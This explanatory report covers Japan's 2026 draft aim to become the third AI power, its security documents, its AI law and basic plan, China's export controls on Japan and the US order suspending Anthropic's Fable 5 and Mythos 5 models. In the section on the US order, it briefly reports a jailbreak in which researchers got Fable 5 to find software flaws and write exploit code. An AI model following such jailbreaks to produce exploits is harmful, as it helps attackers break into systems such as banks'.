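# Japan's draft goal of becoming the third AI power after the United States and China

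## The goal and the policy terms it rests on

In November 2026 the Japanese government drafted a declaration that Japan will aim to become a leading nation in artificial intelligence (AI) after the United States and China. Jiji Press reported on 25 November, in *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026), that the government would write the aim into the three documents that set Japan's security policy, all of them under revision. That day officials showed an outline of the economic security sections to the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which broadly approved it.

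As of 6 December 2026, the aim was still a draft, and the Cabinet had not adopted the revised documents. CCTV News, the Chinese state broadcaster, gave 18 December as the government's target date in *日本拟年内修订“安保三文件”* (2026), a report hostile to the revision. It expected the expert council, which has advised on the revision since April, to finish its report the week before.

### The three security documents

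The three documents are the National Security Strategy, the National Defense Strategy and the Defense Buildup Program. The current versions date from 16 December 2022. The National Security Council, where the prime minister and senior ministers settle security policy, decided on them, and the Cabinet then approved them, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan's Security Policy* (2026).

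The three documents form a hierarchy, with the Government of Japan's *National Security Strategy of Japan* (2022) at the top. The government calls it the "supreme national security policy document", and it gives guidance for fields including diplomacy, defence, economic security, space and energy. The Ministry of Defense's overview of the system, *安全保障政策の体系*, describes how the other two follow from it. The National Defense Strategy turns the general guidance into defence goals and ways of reaching them. The Defense Buildup Program sets the level of forces the government wants, the shape of the military in about ten years, a five-year spending total and the quantities of major equipment. The government wrote both strategies to cover roughly ten years, but it is replacing them after four.

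None of the three is a law. A cabinet decision commits the ministries to a common policy, and the Cabinet can make one without a vote in the Diet, Japan's parliament. It creates no duties for companies or citizens, and a later cabinet can replace it.

Such decisions do affect spending. The government's guidelines for the 2026 budget let ministers request the amount they needed for the Defense Buildup Program, as the Ministry of Defense (2025) noted in its own request. The Diet must still approve the money. The program allots 43 trillion yen (about $275 billion) to fiscal years 2023 to 2027, but both houses had yet to approve the 2026 budget when The Diplomat published *Japan Accelerates Defense Buildup With Record Budget and Expanded Unmanned Capabilities*. A number in the documents also gives ministries a target to meet. In 2022 the government set a target of spending 2% of GDP on defence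 by fiscal 2027, and it later moved the date up to fiscal 2025, according to the Ministry of Defense (2026). Jiji Press reported no figure or date for the AI goal.

The government needs a statute to bind companies, and the main one in this field is the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022. METI, the economy ministry, lists the act's four schemes in *経済安全保障に係る産業・技術基盤強化アクションプランについて*. They cover supplies of critical goods, core infrastructure, advanced critical technologies and the withholding of patent applications from publication. For critical goods, the state can offer subsidies and cheap loans, or commission stockpiles and production. An AI aim in the National Security Strategy would not add to these powers, but it could influence how ministries use them and give ministries a reason to ask the Diet for more.

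### Where the 2022 strategy placed economic security

Of the three 2022 documents, only the National Security Strategy dealt with economic security, according to the World Policy Conference's *Understanding Japan's Approach to Economic Security*. The Promotion Act had not defined the term, as the Institute of Geoeconomics observed in *Japan integrated economic security into its new National Security Strategy*. In the strategy, the government defined it as protecting national interests, such as peace, security and prosperity, "by carrying out economic measures". Almost any industrial policy could fit that definition, so it does little on its own to identify which industries matter.

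The government listed five elements of national power in the strategy: diplomatic, defence, economic, technological and intelligence capabilities. It did not include economic security. The National Security Secretariat, which coordinates security policy and drafts the strategy, explained why in *国家安全保障における「経済安全保障」の今後の方向性* (August 2026), a paper on the future direction of economic security. It described national power as the means of achieving the country's security objectives, and economic security policy as one way of getting from that means to those ends, because the policy increases the power Japan can draw on.

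It was one way among several. The strategy has seven groups of approaches, and economic security comes fifth, behind diplomacy, defence, the alliance with the United States and a broad group on protecting the country that includes energy and food supply. Under its own heading the government promised six sets of measures:

- carrying out the Promotion Act and keeping it under review
- making supply chains sturdier, with next-generation semiconductors and rare earths as named priorities
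- reconsidering procurement and prior screening for critical infrastructure
- protecting sensitive data and information
- fostering important technologies and stopping them from leaking abroad
- countering economic coercion by other countries

AI appears in none of the six. The Government of Japan mentioned it elsewhere in the strategy as a new technology that could help analysts process intelligence. Four years later, the government sets a separate aim for AI in an outline based on the premise that diplomacy and defence will depend on economic and technological strength.

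### Autonomy and indispensability

Two ideas from the 2022 strategy carry over to the AI goal. The Liberal Democratic Party had already defined both in its *Recommendations Toward Developing Japan's “Economic Security Strategy”* (2020).

The party defines strategic autonomy as securing people's livelihoods and the normal running of the economy "without depending excessively on other countries, under any circumstances". In practice, this means keeping essential functions going when a foreign supplier or government cuts something off. The official English translation of the 2022 strategy renders the same Japanese word as "self-reliance", which a reader could take to mean that Japan must make everything itself. The party's condition is weaker, because it rules out only excessive dependence and allows for imports, stockpiles and friendly suppliers. Members of the expert council described it as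 a state that does not collapse when shaken, according to the minutes of their August meeting, the Cabinet Secretariat's *総合的な国力から安全保障を考える有識者会議（第３回）議事要旨* (2026). They wanted an economy that could resist pressure and recover quickly if part of it failed.

A country has strategic indispensability when it holds a product or technology that others cannot easily replace. For Japan, pursuing it means increasing the number of sectors in which the rest of the world cannot do without Japan.

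Suppose a group of Japanese hospitals reads chest scans with a foreign AI model that runs on the supplier's computers abroad, and the supplier's government then forbids the company to serve customers in other countries. The harm would depend on three things that the Liberal Democratic Party proposed checking in its recommendations, *「経済安全保障戦略」の策定に向けて* (2020): whether the country can stockpile the item, whether it can find a substitute in an emergency, and how many suppliers there are. Nobody can stockpile access to an online service. A substitute may exist, but doctors would have to test it before trusting it with patients. Having several other good suppliers would not protect the hospitals if they were all under the same foreign government.

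Japan has autonomy in this case if the scans still get read the next day. The hospitals might keep a copy of another model on machines in Japan, or there might still be enough radiologists to read the scans themselves. The definition doesn't require the replacement to be Japanese or as good as what the hospitals lost.

Suppose that only one company, a Japanese one, can make a photoresist pure enough for the most advanced chips. Photoresist is the light-sensitive coating chipmakers use to print circuits onto silicon. A foreign chip factory that lost its supply would have to stop production or make worse chips, and it could need years to develop and test a replacement. Japan would be indispensable in this case, so foreign governments would have a reason to keep trade with it open. A government thinking of cutting Japan off from something else would have to consider what it might lose in return.

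The Liberal Democratic Party wanted the government to take the lead in industries on which daily life depends, such as energy, telecommunications, food and medicine. It left indispensability mainly to companies, with the government helping them to win foreign markets, set international standards and keep sensitive technology from leaking. It also warned that any technology that matters today may be obsolete tomorrow. For example, a position based on supplying one coating would end if chipmakers stopped needing it.

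If the hospitals and the photoresist company were both in Japan, the country would be indispensable in chip materials but have no autonomy in medical AI. Threatening to withhold the coating might persuade the foreign government to restore the service, but the hospitals could not use it to read scans in the meantime. A country could equally have autonomy without being indispensable. If it ran downloaded AI models in its own data centres, on its own electricity, it could cope quite well with a cutoff even if no foreign customer needed anything it makes.

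An irreplaceable product can also depend on imports, so a maker of specialty chemicals could hold a world monopoly and still run short of raw material. The National Security Secretariat notes that Japan imports almost all its fossil fuels and gets more than 90% of its crude oil from the Middle East, and that the 2026 crisis there caused bottlenecks in chemicals made from oil and naphtha.

The third-place goal fits oddly with autonomy and indispensability, because neither is a ranking. Japan could come third in AI by most measures and still lose access overnight to the model its hospitals use. It could also rank well below third and sell a robot part that every manufacturer needs. Whether a higher rank brings more autonomy or indispensability depends on which parts of AI Japan improves.

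A related term is AI sovereignty, a country's ability to decide how AI is supplied, run and used on its territory, whether or not it built the AI. Japanese politicians and experts argued over it in the spring and summer of 2026, after the LDP released its "AI White Paper 2.0". News On Japan's *AI Sovereignty Key to Japan's Future Strategy* covers the white paper.

### The AI stack

Japanese officials sort the parts of AI into a technology stack. The National Security Secretariat defines the stack as a set of layers that depend on one another in operation, including hardware, software, data and infrastructure. A failure in a low layer stops everything above it.

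AI depends first on electric power, because its computers need a large, uninterrupted supply. It then needs chips, mostly specialised processors that do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Data centres house thousands of these chips, with the cooling and network links that keep them working together. People in the field call the resulting computing power "compute". Training a model requires compute, as does every later use of it, so even a country that never trains its own model needs plenty.

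Data is the material a model learns from, such as text, images, measurements and recordings of machines at work. During training, a computer adjusts the model's parameters, which can number in the billions or more, until the model predicts or produces such material well. The finished parameters, also called weights, are in effect the model, so anyone who has them and enough compute can run it.

Three terms for models come up constantly. They describe different properties, so one model can be all three. A foundation model is a large model that its developers trained on broad data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. The hospitals' scan reader, for example, could be a foundation model with extra training on X-rays. A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time, so it can lose that status without changing if better ones appear. An open-weight model is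 one whose developer has published the parameters so that others can run and adapt it on their own machines.

For autonomy, whether a model is open-weight can matter more than who made it. If a hospital has downloaded the weights, its copy is much like a stockpile, because the developer cannot switch it off from abroad. But the hospital still needs chips and power, and it has no claim on the developer's next version. If models improve quickly, a copy that was adequate when the supply stopped will soon be outdated.

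Applications, the top layer of the stack, are the products people use, such as a chatbot, a translation service or the program that shows a doctor the marked-up scan. Some are specialised for one field, such as medicine or manufacturing, and the Secretariat calls these vertical AI. Physical AI perceives and acts in the physical world through robots, vehicles or other machines. It involves several layers of the stack, because a robot needs a model that can handle images and movement as well as words, and that model must learn from records of real machines at work, which are much scarcer than text.

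In the same paper, the National Security Secretariat judges that the United States and China are pursuing autonomy and superiority in every layer. American services dominate among ordinary users, while American and Chinese models are about even among developers who build on open models. The paper says Japan should aim to become indispensable in applications, vertical AI and physical AI because it has high-quality industrial data. The choice is plausible because Japan has many factories and machine makers, but company data is an advantage only if the companies agree to share it or train models on it.

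It also leaves the lower layers exposed. The Secretariat reports growing concern that data centres, electricity and compute could become bottlenecks. A Japanese robot in demand worldwide would give Japan indispensability, but if it ran on a foreign model that the robot's maker could reach only over the internet, a foreign government could stop it, just as it could stop the hospitals' scan reader.

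## Up to December 2025: from late adopter to a national AI plan

Japan began writing AI strategies early but was late to adopt the technology. The government published its first AI technology strategy in March 2017, on Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's instruction. A second, on skills and research, followed in June 2019, and a revision in April 2022 shifted the focus to adoption. *Norms in New Technological Domains*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, attributes the repeated rewriting to a shortage of expertise. Only the communications and economy ministries had officials who knew the technology. The Cabinet Office, which develops strategies for the whole government, relied mostly on staff borrowed from those two ministries for short periods.

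The government worked on AI ethics alongside its strategies. In March 2019 it adopted its "Social Principles of Human-Centric AI", and in January 2022 the economy ministry issued non-binding guidelines for putting such principles into practice. CSIS calls this a "soft-law approach", in which the government publishes guidance and relies on companies to follow it. In its view, most Japanese businesses accept such norms, but guidelines often fail to reach smaller companies, and malicious actors ignore them.

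After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, Japan took the same approach abroad. It hosted the G7 summit in 2023 and led the Hiroshima AI Process, through which the G7 countries drew up an international code of conduct for AI. Japan aligned its business guidelines with the code in April 2024 and set up a Friends Group for the process a month later. CSIS says Japan took an interest in rule-making partly because it could not set standards through market power, as the United States could, or drive global standardisation, as the European Union could. Japan therefore worked on core principles that would keep different countries' rules compatible.

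### The AI law of May 2025

The law began as a plan to regulate AI. In February 2024 a project team of the Liberal Democratic Party outlined a bill that would have required companies with advanced AI systems to notify the government and report to it. CSIS thinks the party wanted to avoid criticism for having inadequate laws if advanced AI caused problems around the world, and doubts that reducing risks within Japan was the main motive.

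The bill that Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba's cabinet sent to the Diet a year later had no reporting requirement and no penalties. In its summary of the law, the Cabinet Office justified it by saying that Japan was behind in developing and using AI and that many of its citizens were anxious about the technology. The Diet passed the law on 28 May 2025. Most of it took effect on 4 June, and the chapters on a national plan and a headquarters followed on 1 September.

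The law requires little of companies, according to the official English text in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025). Businesses that offer or use AI "are to endeavor" to become more efficient and create new industries with it. They "must cooperate" with national and local government measures, but no article sets a punishment for refusing. Citizens are to endeavor to understand AI better.

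If users make fake sexual pictures of real people with a company's image generator, the AI law lets the government investigate and give the company guidance and advice, but not fine it or order it to withdraw the product. To punish anyone, the government would have to use the criminal code or another existing law. The AI law also requires the government to write voluntary guidelines on the proper development and use of AI, in line with international norms.

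Most of the law's firm obligations fall on the government. The law creates an Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and which includes every other minister. The headquarters can ask ministries, local governments and public corporations for documents and explanations. It drafts an AI Basic Plan, which the prime minister takes to the Cabinet for a decision. The plan therefore has the same legal standing as the three security documents.

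A headquarters under the prime minister could in principle end the scattered responsibility of earlier years, but CSIS warned that it might create new divisions within the Cabinet. CSIS also pointed out that Japanese civil servants usually stay in government for their whole careers, which leaves few officials with the technical knowledge to carry out the law.

The law's article on basic principles contains an early form of the later security argument. Under it, Japan is to keep the ability to research and develop AI at home and make its AI industries more competitive internationally, partly because the technology matters for national security. The Diet approved this wording months before Sanae Takaichi became prime minister.

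### Domestic AI becomes a security aim

The headquarters held its first meeting on 12 September 2025, while Ishiba was still prime minister. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, Foreign Minister Takeshi Iwaya told the meeting that AI now determines national power and directly affects security.

Five weeks later, officials told reporters that the plan would therefore warn against relying too heavily on foreign suppliers for a technology that could decide Japan's national power, according to Kyodo News' *Japan to promote domestic AI development for national security* (2025). This is close to the Liberal Democratic Party's 2020 definition of strategic autonomy. The officials expected the plan to call for advanced chips, a successor to the Fugaku supercomputer, and better pay and living conditions for AI researchers. Ishiba had said that Japan should catch up and "reverse" the tide.

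Takaichi replaced Ishiba as prime minister later in October and kept the main parts of this policy, including its slogan. In a policy speech that month, she promised to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Minoru Kiuchi, then science and technology minister, had used the same phrase in the title of a slide presentation on 30 July.

Prime Minister Takaichi gave AI a larger place in economic policy. The Japan Growth Strategy Council, which she set up and chairs, first met on 10 November. Its papers listed 17 areas for investment, as AFP's *Japan PM seeks growth via AI, chips and ships* reported. These included AI, chips, shipbuilding, defence, drugs, critical minerals, quantum computing and nuclear fusion. The council was to finish a growth plan in 2026, but Takaichi told ministers to start at once on whatever did not have to wait for it.

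The new council overlapped with the bodies working on AI. Kiuchi, who had presented the AI agenda at the headquarters in September, was now the minister for growth strategy. Minutes of the council's second meeting, on 24 December, list as a member Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo, who also chaired the expert panel that advised on the AI plan.

### The first AI Basic Plan

The Cabinet adopted the plan on 23 December 2025. The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) gives its central slogan in English as "the most AI-friendly country in the world". The Japanese phrase, also used in Kiuchi's slides and Takaichi's speech, is about how easy it is to develop and use AI. It describes conditions in Japan, such as rules, data, computing power and public trust, and a country could offer good conditions without producing any of the strongest models.

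In its first basic plan on AI, the government wrote that people in Japan were not yet using AI actively in daily life and work, and that the country trailed even some smaller economies in AI investment and development. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025) highlighted the warning that the gap was growing every year. Officials made this passage more critical during December. Their draft from early in the month called Japan's AI investment "surprisingly small" for the size of its economy but did not mention that smaller countries had overtaken it. Neither version names those countries or gives investment figures.

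The government argued that basic research in AI lies close to practical use, so slow adoption had become a major obstacle to development. Much of the plan therefore aimed to get AI into use first, in ministries, hospitals, factories and schools. Their experience would produce data and reveal problems, and Japanese developers would build products to solve them. Japan could then sell those products abroad and reduce its digital deficit, the amount by which its payments for foreign digital services exceed its earnings from foreign sales of its own.

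However, greater use of AI could deepen the dependence on foreign suppliers that the government wanted to limit. If a Japanese company adopts an American chatbot, it pays an American supplier, and Japanese developers learn something only if the company shares its data or problems with them. When the headquarters approved the plan on 19 December, Internal Affairs Minister Yoshimasa Hayashi called for stronger domestic development to avoid relying too much on foreign generative AI, according to the meeting's minutes.

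The plan's supply-side measures cover most of the AI stack, with particular attention to physical AI and AI for scientific research. The Cabinet Office names the ministries responsible for each item but gives almost no deadlines or funding amounts. In one of the few measurable promises, the government said it would immediately double the staff of the AI Safety Institute, the public body that evaluates AI models. The benchmark was Britain's equivalent, which had about 200 people.

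The plan's aims include autonomy and indispensability, along with state sovereignty and national security. Officials also strengthened this wording in December. The early draft referred to Japan's ability to research and develop AI independently, and in the version that the headquarters approved, officials added the ability to operate it autonomously. The addition matters for a case like the hospitals with the foreign scan reader, because a country that knows how to build a model may still be unable to run one when a supplier cuts it off.

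### Targets in a draft and the survey behind them

On 5 December 2025, before the plan came out, Jiji Press obtained a draft of it. According to the agency's report, *Japan Aims to Raise Public AI Use to 80 Pct* (2025), the government aimed to raise the share of the public using AI to 50% at first and eventually to 80%, and to attract about 1 trillion yen (roughly $6.5 billion) in private investment for research and development.

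None of these figures is in the plan the Cabinet adopted. The expert panel had discussed targets on the day Jiji obtained the draft, and its members disagreed. Miho Naganuma of the electronics company NEC welcomed numerical targets as a way to make the policy more effective. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer, thought that figures without a sound basis would damage the policy's credibility and that there was no need to force them into the plan yet. Matsuo, the chair, also advised against haste, according to the panel's minutes. Several members worried that organisations would treat adoption as an end in itself. In the final text, the government promised only to set "appropriate benchmarks" and monitor them.

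Two weeks later, on 19 December, Takaichi said at the headquarters that the government would put more than 1 trillion yen into AI measures for the time being. This is separate from the trillion-yen figure in the draft. She hoped the public money would encourage companies to invest as well.

The case for raising public use rested on a survey comparison. In Japan 26.7% of people had used generative AI, against 68.8% in the United States and 81.2% in China. Kyodo News dated the Japanese figure to fiscal 2024, which ended in March 2025, and attributed the comparison to data cited by the government. Neither Kyodo nor Jiji reported how many people were surveyed or how. The method could affect the result because an online survey, for example, would miss people who seldom use the internet, and might miss more of them in one country than in another. Still, a gap of more than 40 percentage points is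 probably too wide for the method alone to explain.

The draft's targets look modest compared with these figures. At 50%, Japan would still have been well below the American level of fiscal 2024, and at 80% it would roughly have matched China's. Japanese use was also rising quickly. According to 客观日本's *10代中心 55％に利用者急増 内閣府消費者委員会生成 AI調査* (2026), an official survey found in February 2026 that 55% of people aged ten and over used generative AI. Differences between the surveys make the size of the increase uncertain.

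### An ambition without a rank

In the adopted plan, the government wrote of leading the world in particular activities, such as open model development and physical AI, and of making Japan a hub for AI innovation. It did not say what place Japan should hold among AI powers. Economy Minister Ryosei Akazawa came closer to a ranking on 19 December, when he said he wanted to help build the country with the highest rate of AI use in the world. But first place in adoption would be little evidence of Japan's strength as a developer.

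The expert panel's discussion suggests why a general ranking would have been awkward. Fukuoka called comparison with the United States and China unrealistic and proposed that Japan aim to at least match Britain, Germany, France and South Korea. Ren Ito, a co-founder of the Tokyo AI company Sakana AI, said that Japan had less of a presence than South Korea at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. Hiroaki Kitano, Sony's chief technology fellow, did not think Japan could suddenly produce a company as large as the American technology giants. He suggested working with other countries on open models and competing in fields such as manufacturing, agriculture and food.

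Takaichi's own language was more forceful. "AI will dictate our national power," the prime minister told the headquarters on 19 December, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan*, and it was time to "launch a counteroffensive". The instructions that followed were practical:

- give more than 100,000 government employees access to Gennai, the government's own generative AI tool, from May 2026
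- develop a trustworthy domestic foundation model for robots and other physical AI
- build the AI Safety Institute up towards 200 people
- expand the plan by the summer of 2026, with investment targets and a roadmap for public and private spending

Under the last instruction, working groups met from February 2026 to prepare a revision, which the Cabinet Office (2026) published in July.

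## January to June 2026: Chinese export controls and the US suspension of Anthropic's models

While Japanese officials prepared the revised AI plan in the first half of 2026, China and the United States each cut off products that Japan used. China stopped most shipments of several metals that manufacturers need for magnets and chipmaking. The United States ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, to block foreigners from using its two most capable models. The Liberal Democratic Party had cutoffs of this kind in mind when it defined strategic autonomy in 2020.

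### China's three rounds of controls

China had been tightening controls on mineral exports for years before it singled out Japan. It restricted gallium and germanium in August 2023, then graphite, antimony and tungsten, and then seven rare earths in April 2025, according to a chronology by the National Security Secretariat. Rare earths are metals that manufacturers use, often in small amounts, in magnets, coatings and alloys.

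In November 2025 Prime Minister Takaichi made remarks about defending Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, and relations between the two governments broke down. In 2026 China announced three sets of export controls that apply only to Japan, all on dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technologies with both civilian and military uses.

| Announced | What China prohibited or restricted | Japanese entities listed |
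| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 January | All dual-use exports to Japan's military, for military purposes, or for any other use that adds to Japan's military strength | No list; the rule depends on the user and the purpose |
| 24 February | All dual-use exports to entities on a control list; stricter licensing for entities on a watch list | 20 on the control list, 20 on the watch list |
| 29 June | The same measures, for further entities | 20 on the control list, 20 on the watch list |

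The January rule stayed in force alongside the lists, as the lawyers Ruixin Jiang and Yi Xiong pointed out after the February round. Chinese officials can still block a shipment to a Japanese company on neither list if they decide that the goods would help Japan's military.

China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM (2026), explained the lists in a statement on 29 June. Exporters may not sell dual-use items to an entity on the control list. People and organisations outside China may not supply such an entity with dual-use items of Chinese origin either, so under Chinese law a trading house in Singapore could not resell them to a listed shipyard. To supply an entity on the watch list, an exporter needs an individual licence, a risk assessment and a written promise that the goods will not strengthen Japan's military. The usual time limit for licensing decisions does not apply, so the ministry can delay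 a sale indefinitely without refusing it.

The February control list included subsidiaries of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and Kawasaki Heavy Industries, as Zhang reported in *China Bars ‘Dual-Use’ Exports to 20 Japanese Entities Over ‘Remilitarization’ Concerns* (2026). China put the carmaker Subaru on the watch list. In June it added the National Institute for Defense Studies, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, to the control list. China's commerce ministry cited Japan's "remilitarization" and alleged pursuit of nuclear weapons, and said normal trade would not suffer.

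### Shipments of metals and magnets

The trade figures do not fit that assurance well. China exported no dysprosium or terbium oxide to Japan from November 2025 to May 2026, according to Reuters' *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed* (2026), and Reuters found that it sent neither metal in June. Magnet makers add small amounts of both so that magnets stay strong in hot motors. Japan also received only 18 tonnes of Chinese yttrium oxide from January to September 2026, down from 887 tonnes in the same months of 2025, according to 凤凰网's *中国氧化钇1至9月对日出口降至18吨，较去年同期887吨骤减约98%* (2026).

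Shipments of gallium, a metal used in chips, were less consistent. Business Recorder's *China's rare earths curbs extend pressure on supply to Japan* (2026) reported that they stopped after December and that one large consignment left China in May, but none followed in June.

For at least the first few months, Japanese carmakers could still buy finished Chinese magnets, although Japanese magnet makers could not buy Chinese dysprosium. Chinese magnet exports to Japan rose by 9.5% in January and February, to 444 tonnes, according to Kitco's *China's rare earth exports rise, shipments to US fall* (2026). They fell in May, and in July they were 52.2% lower than a year earlier. In August the drop was 17.1%, according to China Economic Review's *Japan's rare earth imports see continued decline as China's trade limits continue* (2026).

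None of the three announcements prohibits sales to civilian buyers, but when exports of a metal fall to zero, civilian buyers get none. Many of the affected materials go into electric cars and chip factories, although Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals* describes them as mainly related to the defence industry. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counts discretion and opacity among the strengths of China's system. If a licence does not arrive, a foreign buyer cannot tell whether the cause is administrative delay or a political decision.

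### Stockpiles and warnings in Japan

Japan's public response was cautious. The Star's *Japan calls for 'smooth' trade after reports of China snags* (2026) reported that on 9 January Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara said China's controls on rare earths were seriously affecting the global supply chain and Japan would "take necessary measures if required". By May the economy ministry was releasing stockpiles where necessary but gave no details, according to Reuters' *China cuts Japan off from some materials amid diplomatic spat* (2026). Economy Minister Akazawa was in China that month, the most senior Japanese official to visit since the dispute began.

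The stockpiles existed because China had already slowed rare earth exports to Japan in 2010. They explain much of the uneven effect on companies. A Western customer told Reuters that Shin-Etsu, a major magnet maker, had stopped taking new orders for magnets containing dysprosium. The components maker TDK expected no major impact, and Mitsubishi Motors had said in February that it had enough rare earths until the middle of the year.

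Nearly 200 company filings to the Tokyo Stock Exchange mentioned rare earths in May and June. In more than two-thirds of them, companies said export controls were hurting their business or might do so. Not all of these filings were evidence of actual shortages. The watchmaker Citizen told Reuters that its production and earnings had not suffered, and Omron, which makes medical devices, said the effect was not significant. Yuriy Humber, who runs a consultancy in Tokyo, expected big problems after a year of restrictions and thought the government wanted to avoid causing panic.

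New supply will take longer than that. Lynas, an Australian company that Japan has helped fund, produced eight tonnes of dysprosium and terbium in the first quarter of 2026. China had sent Japan about 14 tonnes a month in 2024, so Lynas could have replaced less than a fifth of the Chinese supply even if it had sold Japan its entire output. Shin-Etsu planned its first new rare earth refinery since 2008.

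The cutoff also affected the hardware that Japan's AI plans rely on. Yttrium oxide coats parts inside chipmaking equipment, as TrendForce's *China Rare-Earth Curbs Send Japan Dysprosium Imports Down 82% in 1H26* (2026) explains. Robots need compact, powerful motors, which usually contain rare earth magnets, so the government's plan to specialise in physical AI depends partly on metals that China controls. In October, the Financial Times reported that Japan's yttrium stocks would run out within months, but Kihara denied it. A large Japanese electronic components maker said it was relying on its existing stocks and worried about what would come next.

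### The US order of 12 June

Anthropic unveiled its Mythos model in April 2026 and at first gave access to only about 50 companies and organisations. Mythos was very good at finding software vulnerabilities, which could help banks repair their systems but also help criminals break into them. On 29 May, Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama said US officials had told her that the Japanese government and trusted Japanese financial institutions would get access, according to remarks published by the Financial Services Agency (2026). On 2 June she confirmed that they were among about 150 organisations that had just received it, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026).

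A week later Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. It offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time (early Saturday morning in Japan), Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order included the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Legally, the Commerce Department was requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring the models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied on its powers over emerging technologies essential to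 national security and over items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

The department cited national security but gave Anthropic no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the tasks with less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and they found the same flaws. This weakens the technical case for the order, although Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the result.

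The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Its customers also share one cloud service, which made it impractical to block only foreign users, as Stanciuc explained in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026). Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, and asked Amazon's cloud division to remove them for "all users in all regions", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Anthropic's other models kept working.

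Earlier US controls on AI had focused on chips and the tools used to make them. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had treated remote use of cloud software as not being an export. Mayer Brown noted that a bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. If the department's new reading holds, the department could also apply it to other American AI services that people use from abroad.

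### How access returned

The department eased the order in stages. On 26 June it let certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. A source told Reuters that this covered more than 100 companies and institutions (*US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). Anthropic said it could now supply US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained suspended. On the same day, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request.

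The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users worldwide, including those in Japan, regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July after about two and a half weeks without it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent that time making sure Fable was in "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

Users in Japan regained access on the same terms as users elsewhere. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often, and these went to an older model, Opus 4.8. Subscribers on most paid plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they needed credits to use it.

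Mythos 5 mattered more to Japan's banks, but the date of its return is less clear. On 30 June Anthropic was still talking with the US government about access for its international partners. The next day it wrote in a brief update that access to both models was back, but it named no country or institution.

### Katayama's response and the banks' alternatives

In the first official Japanese reaction, on 16 June, Katayama said that the suspension was "not necessarily a major issue", because Japan was still setting up its testing environment, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026). She worried more that three days of public release had given attackers an opportunity, and said little about dependence. The United States had not yet given an official explanation, and Japan was raising the matter with Washington around the G7 summit in Evian. If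 Washington was going to decide who received what information, she wanted Japan to have most-favoured treatment.

Banks also talked mainly about cyberattacks. On 18 June the chair of Japan's banking lobby warned that lenders might have to suspend cash machines and online banking if advanced AI seriously threatened their systems (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan bank lobby warns of potential service disruptions due to AI-enabled cyberattacks*, 2026). In *米国政府はなぜ最先端 AI を停止させたのか*, 新田 and 田邉 (2026), analysts at the Daiwa Institute of Research, called the US order a turning point in AI governance and attributed it to a fear within the Trump administration that AI was becoming powerful enough to affect national security directly.

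By 24 June Katayama had an alternative to Mythos in Google's CodeMender, a tool that finds vulnerabilities and writes the repairs. Google would offer it to Japan's three largest banks, which *3 Japan Megabanks Eligible to Use Google's Advanced AI Tool* identifies as MUFG Bank, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corp. and Mizuho Bank. OpenAI was already supplying its own product. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told Katayama that Mythos would be back soon, so she expected the banks to be able to compare three suppliers.

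Katayama particularly liked that Google has data centres in Japan, because the banks would not have to send their source code abroad, according to the Financial Services Agency. Local data centres help keep the code confidential but do not protect against a cutoff, since Amazon removed Anthropic's models in every region. All three suppliers are American, so the US government could stop all of them. Two days later, OpenAI restricted its new model at that government's request. Katayama also raised the possibility of open-source products from China, and said that Japan would have to consider the risk of misuse.

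### Two cutoffs compared

In both cases a government ministry stopped supply by controlling licences, without needing a new law, and Japanese customers could not restore it by paying more. The Chinese and American governments cited national security and left foreign buyers to infer much of the reasoning.

China and the United States had different aims. China was punishing Japan in a political dispute and asked it to change its defence policy. The United States had no quarrel with Japan, whose users lost access because they were foreign and Anthropic could not tell them apart from Americans. Katayama could ask Bessent when the service would return. In October, after the US suspension, Japan reportedly asked Washington to help persuade China to ease its export controls, and the Chinese foreign ministry responded to the report by defending the controls, according to Global Times' *Export controls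 on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026).

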